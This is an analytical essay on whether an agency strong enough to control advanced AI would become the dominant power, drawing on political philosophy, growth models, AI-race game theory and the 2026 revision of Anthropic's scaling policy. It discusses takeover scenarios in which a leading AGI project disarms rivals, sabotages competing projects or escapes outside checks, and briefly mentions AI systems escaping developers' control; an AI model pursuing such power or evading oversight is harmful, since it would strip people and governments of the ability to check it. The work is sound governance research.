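# Whether a government agency strong enough to control advanced AI would itself become the dominant power

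## The argument and its terms

Some researchers and AI company founders have proposed that a public agency should decide who may build and use the most advanced artificial intelligence. They argue that AI that outperforms people would give great power to whoever held it, and that rivals rushing to get it first would take risks with everybody's safety. But an agency able to stop every company and state from building such AI would itself need a great deal of power. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) asks who controls those who control the AI, and treats this as the ancient political problem of who guards the guards.

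Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Superintelligence might follow soon after AGI, because AGI could itself do the work of improving AI. The rapid, self-reinforcing progress that would result is called an intelligence explosion.

In practice, controlling AI means controlling compute, model weights and model specifications. Compute is the chips and processing time that developers use to train and run AI. They measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training produces the model weights, which are the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with enough compute and a copy of the weights, even a stolen one, can run the model. A model specification is a document that says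 how a model should behave and whose instructions it should follow. Amending a chatbot's specification is a product decision, but the right to amend a superintelligence's would be something closer to a political office.

A controller, finally, is any agency, national or international, that decides who may build and use advanced AI.

### The five steps

The argument that a controller would become the strongest power of all runs like this:

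1. Superhuman AI gives its holder an enormous advantage.
2. Competition for that advantage erodes caution.
3. Safety therefore needs a controller that no developer or state can escape.
4. Such a controller must be stronger than everyone it controls.
5. It would therefore be the dominant power.

A critic can dispute any of these steps, starting with the enormous advantage, which is only a forecast. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from a research organisation, describes how the first AGI project could reach a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. But the note also describes a possibility in which AI progress runs into bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope. The outcome depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts, and how much the leading project relies on outside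 suppliers. Carvalho argues that if AGI turns out to be cheap to develop and run, the leading companies will lose much of their market power. He thought this more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model in January 2025. Cheap AGI would only partly help the critic's case, because it would shrink any one holder's advantage but increase the number of holders somebody would have to watch.

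The claim about caution fails if developers have good selfish reasons to be careful. A company that expects its system to escape its control stands to lose along with everyone else, and a handful of leading developers might reach an agreement. Carvalho says only that competition *could* push AI companies to take greater risks and prioritize safety less.

Step 3 combines two claims, that safety needs a controller and that the controller must leave no gaps. Someone might reject the first because cheap, public methods would make AI safe without a controller, or the second because catching most dangerous projects would be good enough. Or they might accept both claims but doubt that anyone can build such a controller. If they are right, no dominant agency appears, and the danger that was supposed to justify one remains.

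The problem in step 4 is the word "everyone", because a controller can be stronger than each party it controls without being stronger than all of them together. A police force is much weaker than all citizens combined, but it keeps order because they seldom all resist at once. A controller can also borrow its strength. A tax inspector can close down a firm far larger than the tax office because courts and police back the inspector. An AI controller could work in the same way, but then the power would belong to whoever lends it, and the concern would be that the lender becomes dominant.

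The last step of the argument infers that the agency would be dominant because it would be the strongest. This inference fails if control of the agency's power is divided among several parties who must agree before using it, or if outsiders can still shut the agency down.

These objections all depend on how large an advantage superhuman AI confers. If the advantage is modest, there is less need for a controller and less reason to fear one. If it is large enough to justify the agency, the agency cannot be described as just another regulator. And if superhuman AI would make the agency unbeatable, it would do the same for a company or a foreign state. The obvious solution is an agency that does not have the AI itself.

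### Inspecting and building, national and international

An inspecting agency can monitor and stop AI projects but builds no advanced AI itself. Its power consists of legal authority, access to other people's buildings and records, and force that usually belongs to someone else. It loses most of that power if its member governments stop cooperating. A building agency controls AI development and is also the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI. It has the model weights, compute and staff, so it gains whatever advantage superhuman AI confers.

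Forethought explains how control of the first AGI project could turn into government. Someone has to decide what specification the first AGI will follow, and the most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say, including on how to read unclear passages and whether to change the document. The board would then control the project's AI systems and, by default, any later systems they build. After a large enough intelligence explosion, the project might automate almost the whole economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. Forethought rightly calls this list speculative. The note is about the first AGI project, whoever runs it, rather than a regulator. But an agency that built AI itself and was founded before AGI existed would be that first project, and the law would ban a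 second.

A project's chance of becoming a de facto world government also depends on who outside it could resist it. Forethought thinks the chance is lowest for a private company, because the company's own government has far more hard power and can monitor and seize it. No one has that power over a project run by a single government, though other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking components until they got access to the weights. A consortium of governments would have more hard power and fewer adversaries, and it could include the entire semiconductor supply chain. That chain depends on a few companies. Carvalho reports that one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes 92 percent of the world's most advanced processors and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the equipment that prints them. So the five-step argument is strongest for an international building agency, because it would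 hold the AI itself, answer to no single government and face the fewest outsiders able to resist it.

Forethought still tentatively prefers a multilateral project to a national one, because if one member government turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it from within the project. Making the agency international therefore adds internal checks but weakens external ones, which is an improvement only if the members keep real control over what the agency does.

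### Three meanings of "dominant"

A controller could be dominant over companies. Any regulator that can revoke a licence has some of this power, and people who want AI regulation want the agency to have it. A controller could also be dominant over the government that created it, if it could ignore or replace the people who gave it its mandate. This is the guardianship dilemma, in which a force strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. Finally, a controller could be dominant over other states, including those that never agreed to its existence.

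An agency can be dominant in one of these senses without being dominant in the others. A national inspectorate might have power over every AI company and still lose its budget in one parliamentary vote. A national building agency might obey its own government faithfully while that government used it to dictate terms to the rest of the world, in which case the dominant power is the government. Steps 1 to 4 give strong support to the claim that a controller would dominate companies, but much less to the claim that it would dominate its creators or foreign states. An argument that moves from the first claim to the second is missing a step.

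The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that an agency can dominate people even if it behaves well. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* quotes his definition, on which one party has dominating power over another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. A party can therefore dominate another without ever interfering. In a conversation that Persuasion published, Pettit gives the example of the British Parliament of the 1760s, which lifted the stamp tax on the American colonies while declaring that it had the right to tax them as it wished. The colonists objected to Parliament having that power, even though it was treating them kindly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Pettit's view with the liberal one that Isaiah Berlin made famous, on which freedom is the absence of interference.

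Pettit argues that domination ends only when the powerful are checked from outside, however good their intentions. In Forethought's scenario, the victorious project might give power back, for instance by handing the weights to political leaders, but Forethought observes that this would be the project's choice. On Pettit's view, a world that depends on that choice is already dominated. Pettit (2016) applies the same standard internationally in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, which describes a world in which no people is dominated by another state, an international agency or a multinational corporation. An unchecked AI company therefore fails the standard just as an unchecked controller does.

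*Does a Mugger Dominate?* argues that the mere capacity to interfere is too broad to pick out domination as a social fact, since many people can harm many others. This matters here because, by that test, most armies already dominate most people. Much therefore depends on whether the power is "arbitrary", meaning that it does not answer to those it affects. The ideal of non-domination also does not rule out a world authority as such. Pettit, in *A republican law of peoples*, assumes that states are here to stay, but Nathan Wood, in *Republican International Relations*, starts from the same definition and argues for working towards a global state that could itself meet the requirements of non-domination.

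### The older form of the problem

Political philosophers argued over steps 3 to 5 long before anyone applied them to machines. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes reasoned that people cannot keep the peace by promises alone, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He argued that they need a common power, and that how large it must be depends on the enemy they fear. The command must also be permanent, since people who unite for one war fall out when it is over. Hobbes thought the only solution was for people to confer all their power and strength on one man or one assembly. He held that this sovereignty could come about by agreement or by conquest. An AI controller that states set up by treaty would fit the first route, and Forethought's runaway project is close to the second.

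John Locke gave the classic reply. Under an absolute ruler, subjects can take their quarrels with each other to a judge, but no judge can hear their quarrels with the ruler, who keeps all the freedom people had without law and also has an army. Locke wrote that accepting this for the sake of safety is like guarding against polecats and foxes but thinking it safe to be eaten by lions. He still wanted government, but with the lawmaking power in collective bodies whose members live under the laws they make. His comparison works only if subjects are less dangerous to each other than the ruler is to them. Carvalho imagines an AI industry able to cut whole countries off from applications they depend on, and developers that powerful would be as dangerous as the ruler.

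In *Federalist 51*, written in 1788 to defend the proposed American constitution, James Madison argued that those designing a government must first enable it to control the governed and then oblige it to control itself. Elections were his main safeguard. As a further precaution, he wanted to divide power between two levels of government and again between departments, so that one officeholder's ambition would check another's. He added that the means of defence must match the danger of attack, and he wanted to split the legislature because it is naturally the strongest branch. Likewise, a check on an agency that builds and holds superhuman AI would have to be strong enough to match it. Madison also distrusted any protector whose will is independent of the society it protects, since it might turn against all parties.

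### Early statements about AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), called this end state a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. An agency with inescapable control over AI would have much of the first power almost simply by doing its job, because stopping everyone else from building superintelligence also stops them from building the thing most likely to threaten it. It would not necessarily have the power to tax or draw borders, though.

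Bostrom's case for a singleton is close to the modern case for a controller. A singleton could end dangerous arms races and keep a single state or elite from gaining a decisive technological lead and using it against everyone else. He noted that the winner of such a race might form a singleton anyway, and argued that one created beforehand could share the benefits more equally. The drawback is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When an ordinary state goes bad, rivals may overtake or invade it, its people can leave, and better-run countries offer a model for reform. A bad singleton has no neighbours, so none of these checks would apply, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. Bostrom still thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

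He also described a version with no central office, in which followers of a moral code favour one another, making it in holdouts' interest to join. If such a code could govern AI development, it would provide the coordination in step 3 without an agency, but people would still need to be able to monitor and enforce compliance.

The idea of a controller reached the AI industry in May 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI signed the company's *Governance of superintelligence*. It called for an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world, to oversee any AI effort above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could begin by voluntarily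 adopting parts of this, and individual countries could follow. Weaker models would stay free of licences and audits. The authority would address only existential risk, and individual countries would decide questions such as what an AI may say.

This is an inspecting agency. The same text also suggests a joint project, set up by major governments, that many existing efforts would become part of. That is closer to a building agency. The text presents it as one way to coordinate the leading developers; another is an agreed limit on how fast capability may grow each year. It rejects an outright halt, partly because stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might not work. But an authority over every large effort would also have to find hidden ones, and the text proposes doing so by tracking compute and energy use. This is much less intrusive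 than general surveillance as long as dangerous AI needs a great deal of both. The text says little about oversight. It holds that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but that it is not yet known how to design a mechanism for this. It does not say who could overrule the authority itself.

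## How large an advantage superhuman AI would give its holder

The claim that superhuman AI would give its holder an enormous advantage depends on a sequence of events. One developer gets ahead of the others. Its AI becomes good enough to do AI research, so its progress speeds up while its rivals still depend mostly on people, and the lead widens. The developer then uses its better AI to make money, develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or persuade people, and finally uses these means to stop anyone from catching up, at which point it has a decisive strategic advantage. The early events are easy to observe, and some have already happened, but the evidence for the later ones is mostly models and analogies.

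Forethought's list of what the first AGI project might do later includes manoeuvring others into compliance without force, sabotaging rival projects, and seizing the resources of space and keeping everyone else away from them. Some steps are much harder than others. Automating 99 percent of the economy would require building an enormous number of robots, whereas good hackers could sabotage a rival's data centre. A project that could sabotage its rivals early could then take longer over the other steps.

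### What a few months are worth

Suppose AI capability, on some measure, doubles every d months, and a rival follows the same path as the leader but L months behind. The leader's capability doubles L/d times in L months, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d).

| Lead | Capability doubles every 4 months | Capability doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2x | 16x |
| 12 months | 8x | 4,096x |

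This gap in capability will grow if everyone's progress gets faster, even if the lead stays the same number of months. A lead that is harmless now might therefore not be harmless later. The calculation also assumes that the rival speeds up on the same schedule. If the leader's AI can do research and the rival's cannot yet, the lead in months will grow too.

The doubling time in this calculation represents speed, one of the three variables Forethought names. Another is scale, mainly how long the rapid progress lasts. Suppose capability normally doubles every four months, but automated research causes a two-month burst of monthly doublings. A rival four months behind will go through the same burst four months later. When the leader's burst ends, its last four months of progress contain two fast doublings and half an ordinary one, so its advantage has risen from 2x to about 5.7x. Four months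 after that, the rival has had its own burst and the advantage is back to 2x. A six-month burst would raise the advantage to 16x and hold it there for two months. In both cases the increase is temporary, and the outcome depends on whether the leader can do something irreversible before its advantage shrinks.

The size of the advantage also depends on how independent its holder is of outsiders. A developer that makes fast progress can still be easy to stop if it needs new foreign chips every few months.

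None of these factors is a ratio of power, partly because the scale is arbitrary. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines capability as the exponential of a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many test results. Each extra point therefore multiplies capability by about 2.7. This definition is legitimate, and the paper's results do not depend on it. But it turns a gap of eight points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, into a factor of almost 3,000, and nobody thinks that GPT-5.5 made OpenAI 3,000 times as powerful.

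Even if AI capability had a natural scale, the size of a lead on that scale would not determine the size of the advantage it gives. Sixteen times as much research does not produce sixteen times as many tanks, because tanks also need steel and factories. In other contests, a small lead gives a large advantage. A program slightly better than its rivals at finding software flaws may be the only one to find the flaw that gives access to a network.

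### How far ahead the leaders are

GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, no model has led for as long since, and the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. A seven-week lead gives a 1.3x advantage in capability if capability doubles every four months, and 3x if it doubles monthly. Either would be a poor basis for world domination, but companies may stay ahead for longer than models do, because a company can replace its own leading model with a newer one.

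Other followers are further behind. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months. The newest figures on its *Open-weight models* page are larger but cover particular skills. Open-weight models trail by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly (September 2026) and by six to seven months in cyber capabilities (October 2026). Epoch AI also found that, from 2023 to about the end of 2025, every model at the frontier came from the United States and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. A seven-month lead amounts to a 3.4x advantage at a four-month doubling time and a 128x advantage at a one-month doubling time, so a country's lead could become dangerous sooner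 than a company's.

These comparisons mostly involve models that companies have announced or released, but a company can use a model before the public sees it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could discover software vulnerabilities autonomously. By then, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic's partners had already been using the model to find and fix bugs ahead of its public release. During an intelligence explosion, the leader would have an even stronger reason to keep its best model to itself, because the model would be doing the research. Public rankings would then understate the leader's advantage.

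### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

AI companies now use their own models heavily to build the next ones. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote code themselves until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 worked with agents that write and edit entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's figures that Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before the preview of Claude Code, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. Anthropic also compared Claude with human researchers at deciding what to do next in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025.

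OpenAI has reported similar signs. In July 2026 it said that the share of its research compute that AI used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced an OpenAI chart showing the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

All of this evidence comes from companies with an interest in the story, and most of it measures activity. A company that produces eight times as much code does not necessarily have eight times as many good ideas. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1 percent took about 16 hours of human work. It then gave six AI models an already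 highly optimised version of the task and budgets of up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that the models made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps pick apples, and cites several researchers who think the agents have so far taken only the low-hanging fruit.

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether the gains compound. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their model this happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

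- The return to research, meaning the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this number at 1.
- The response of research effort to AI capability. There is almost no direct evidence on this one.
- The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, which they estimate at 6.5 from the relation between ECI scores and training compute.

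The unknown number, the gain in research productivity from each additional ECI point, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. To see how close the industry is, the economists compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower in February 2025. Early estimates of how much AI helped engineers were not clearly above zero, but Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well short of the required 15. The economists also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

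So the feedback exists, but on this estimate progress would slow down again if companies stopped adding chips and people. The estimate is fragile. The 9 percent is an average over more than a year in which the effect was probably growing. The threshold also depends on the inputs. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, another estimate the paper lists, and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which is below 9. Faster growth in research effort would raise it again, and OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests that effort has been growing faster. In a note that METR (2026) published, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute was by 2029. The median expert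 said 20 percent, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of prediction, said 8 percent.

Chips are the most obvious bottleneck. Epoch AI has estimated that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. A million automated researchers without chips to test their ideas would spend most of their time waiting. Some algorithmic improvements also help only in very large training runs. New data centres need power, money and permission, and local opposition helped stop at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

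The acceleration may also stay narrow. AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in those fields in the near term than across the whole economy. A developer whose AI advanced this way would become formidable at hacking well before it could run factories or negotiate treaties equally well.

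Rapid change doesn't require a feedback loop, either. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, we should expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade, even if compute stops growing. If many developers have such AI, though, this progress would be very disruptive without making any one of them dominant.

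### Turning better AI into power

The power that a lead in AI gives its holder is easiest to see in cyber operations. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Disclosure mostly helps defenders, but whoever has the best model learns of the flaws first and can choose to report or exploit them. The advantage does not last, because weaker models catch up. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

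Persuasion is harder to assess. An AI that argues better than any person can still fail to persuade someone who will not talk to it, or whose interests plainly conflict with what it proposes. Military power takes longer to build than cyber power because it requires industry, so the military advantage depends on how much industrial capacity a lead in AI can add.

When all countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson says he thinks AGI could change this. If AI and robots can do all the work, a country can invest its output in more of them, which then produce more output, and its growth rate rises. He notes that most economists do not expect growth to accelerate significantly.

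His illustration uses the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is how strongly output feeds back into growth. Under this formula, output reaches infinity at a finite date, and a larger economy gets there sooner. No real economy would do that, but the formula illustrates how a lead can widen before that date. If one country starts twice as large as another, it is three times as large halfway to the date when its own output would become infinite, six times as large four-fifths of the way there, and 51 times as large at 98 percent.

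Because countries that trade grow together, the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow a bloc made up of every other country. Davidson concludes that a country or alliance needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He finds it plausible that a lead in AI would take the United States past half, and notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than that.

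No country makes advanced chips entirely on its own, which seems to give foreign suppliers a strong check on whichever country leads in AI. Davidson argues that the leader could weaken this check by decoupling gradually, or could accept a temporary loss. In his example, a sudden break cuts every country's output to a third, so the leader's share of the total doesn't change. Whether a government would accept that loss depends on how fast it can recover. An economy that doubles every year would recover in about 19 months, while one that doubles every 30 years, as economies have in recent history, would need nearly half a century. Foreign suppliers therefore have a lot of leverage before an intelligence explosion but may have little after it, so they would have to use it early, when the danger was still only predicted.

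Davidson is most persuaded by the objection that followers can copy what leaders had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced o1, its published performance graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Followers can also buy access to a model and train another on its answers, or buy a robot and take it apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would earn the most by sending their AI's designs abroad, which would put the new machines there too. However, copying might be slower if AI systems did nearly all of a project's research, because spies would have fewer people to recruit.

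Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Its government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies, and he doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do that unless a small group seized power or an alliance blocked the sales to exclude authoritarian rivals. An AI controller's job would be to keep advanced AI out of unauthorised hands, so a country with a strong one would already have much of the coordination he thinks the United States lacks.

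A lead could also become permanent if the leader used it to claim the energy and materials of the solar system, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of those resources, because other countries would anticipate the attempt.

A single company would find it much harder to outgrow the rest of the world. The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. If a company had acquired $1 trillion of it and had nine months before a rival matched its AI, it would need to double its capital every month to end up with more than everyone else combined. Davidson estimated that capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI, though he later wrote that faster doubling looked more plausible if measured from the end of a burst of software progress.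 The company would also need its government not to intervene.

### The American nuclear monopoly

History has one clear case of a state that alone held a new and overwhelming weapon. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and no other country had one until the Soviet test of August 1949. Those four years are much longer than any recent lead in AI, and having the only bombs was a greater advantage than having 2x or 16x as many as a rival. The United States still did not come to rule the world. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, and communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. When Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin that June, the United States responded with an airlift.

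Part of the explanation is that the weapon was scarcer than it seemed. The United States had only a handful of bombs in 1946 and about fifty in the middle of 1948, and propeller-driven bombers would have had to carry them deep into the Soviet Union. Bombs that could destroy cities were not enough to occupy a country or keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe, and most of the American army had gone home. Some people still wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. But American leaders were not willing to kill millions of people to prevent a danger that had not yet arrived. It is hard to say how much of the outcome was due to this unwillingness and how much to a lack of military means.

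The American atomic monopoly was also not self-reinforcing, since an atomic bomb cannot design better bombs or mine uranium. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American project, among them the physicist Klaus Fuchs, and its first bomb closely copied an American design. It tested that bomb before 1953, the date the CIA had thought most likely.

Superhuman AI would differ from the early American nuclear monopoly in ways that mostly favour its holder. It could help produce its own successors, and it could do work that otherwise needs soldiers, engineers and administrators, so its holder might be able to govern a defeated country as well as threaten it. If it could disarm rivals without bloodshed, as Forethought imagines, the moral objection that held back American leaders would be much weaker. The main difference that would hurt the holder is that a rival could benefit from theft much sooner.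 The Soviet Union had the plans for a bomb in 1945 but needed four more years to find uranium and build reactors and factories. Someone who stole a model's weights and already had a large data centre could be running the model within days.

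## How competition makes developers less careful

A developer whose rivals are a few months behind, or could steal its weights and catch up in days, has a reason to hurry. Safety work, such as testing a model, investigating odd behaviour or holding back a release, takes time. Some of this work also makes the product better, since customers want an AI that follows their instructions. The worry is that developers will skip precautions that only slow them down.

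### The race to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this worry. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's s is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

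A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. Once the leader has chosen a safety level s, the follower has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, so this is worth (1 − e)s to the follower.
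- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. It then wins and succeeds with that probability, so this is worth almost s − D.

Overtaking is worthwhile if s − D is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most D/e, capped at 1, without making overtaking worthwhile. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2, the risk of disaster is 80 percent at e = 1, 60 percent at e = 0.5 and zero at e = 0.2. In the middle case, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If it chose 0.5 instead, the follower would overtake, because it would get almost 0.3 by overtaking and only 0.25 by letting the leader win. The leader wins the race in all three cases, so the follower affects the risk only because it could overtake. At high enmity, that possibility removes most of the leader's caution.

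The model also covers races in which teams know less about each other. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum. If that maximum is 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these average risks of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

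In the model, the race is usually more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is just behind can tell whether cutting corners would change the result, but a team that doesn't know where it stands can't. When enmity is low and skill counts for little, however, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own. Extra teams also usually add to the danger, because the best two are then likely to be closer together. But if each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for a great deal, adding teams reduces the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

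### Luck, monitoring and trust

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, unlike in most research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A team whose score is k higher than its rival's wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, that probability is 55 percent at m = 1 and 98 percent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches D/e again. When m is low, cutting corners adds little to a team's chance of winning, so the teams stay careful.

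Luck also changes the finding about information, because public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are decisive. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch comes at m = 6, and below that secrecy is more dangerous. They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missile production, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40, and learned that the Soviet Union had four. This is one of four cases, each chosen to illustrate a different prediction, so it shows how the mechanism could work but doesn't test the model.

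*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which human players chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round. The first result fits Armstrong's model, in which the follower is always less careful than the leader. The second suggests that caution can be reciprocal, which a model with a single choice cannot represent.

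In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can watch each other and stop. Each compares how fast further development raises its profits with the risk, over the same period, of a disaster that would end the whole industry. If another month's work would raise profits by 5 percent at a 2 percent risk of disaster, a company carries on whatever its rival does. If the risk is 10 percent, it would rather stop, provided the other stops too. When each company sees immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes past the point where the risk outweighs the gain. But when each learns this only after a long delay, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither company could do better by changing course alone. And if each company has little confidence that the other is rational enough ever to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

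Stopping is permanent in that model, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets companies pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger grows as the most capable AI gets further ahead of what that research can make safe. The companies race when the danger is low and keep pace with safety research out of self-interest when it is high. In between, either outcome can sustain itself. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a company can build up a larger lead before its rival notices. This lag already exists, since Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview before the public could.

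Competition therefore makes developers less careful in some races, those where rivals are close and hate losing to each other, small leads are decisive, and the companies think the danger to themselves is modest.

### What the companies have done

The clearest case of competition weakening a safety promise is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company declines to follow those recommendations unilaterally.

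For AI that can automate research, the security Anthropic recommends for all developers goes well beyond what it plans to guarantee itself. It recommends that every developer of such AI be able to make a strong case that even attackers backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. Its own plan is to complete ambitious research projects on security, with no guarantee about the result.

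Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Anthropic also cited the lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles Armstrong's formula, in which a developer with a small lead (D) cannot be cautious without falling behind.

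Armstrong's model can also test Anthropic's reasoning, and the result depends on the number of rivals. Suppose e = 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead of a single follower. If both race, the risk of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader instead commits to complete safety, the follower overtakes it but only has to cut its own safety to just under 0.8, so the risk falls to about 20 percent. Now add a third team, 0.1 behind the second. If the leader again commits to complete safety, the other two race each other, the winner's safety level is only 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the risk rises to 80 percent. Anthropic has several close rivals, so its argument is reasonable, but each of those rivals can make the same argument.

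Anthropic noted that the situation it was preparing for had not yet arisen, so it has so far weakened a promise without changing its practice. The new policy also requires regular public reports on risk and includes commitments that apply when Anthropic can be confident that its competitors are making the same effort. The July 2026 version still has an appendix on these commitments. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. But that freedom is much weaker than a commitment to pause, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its word.

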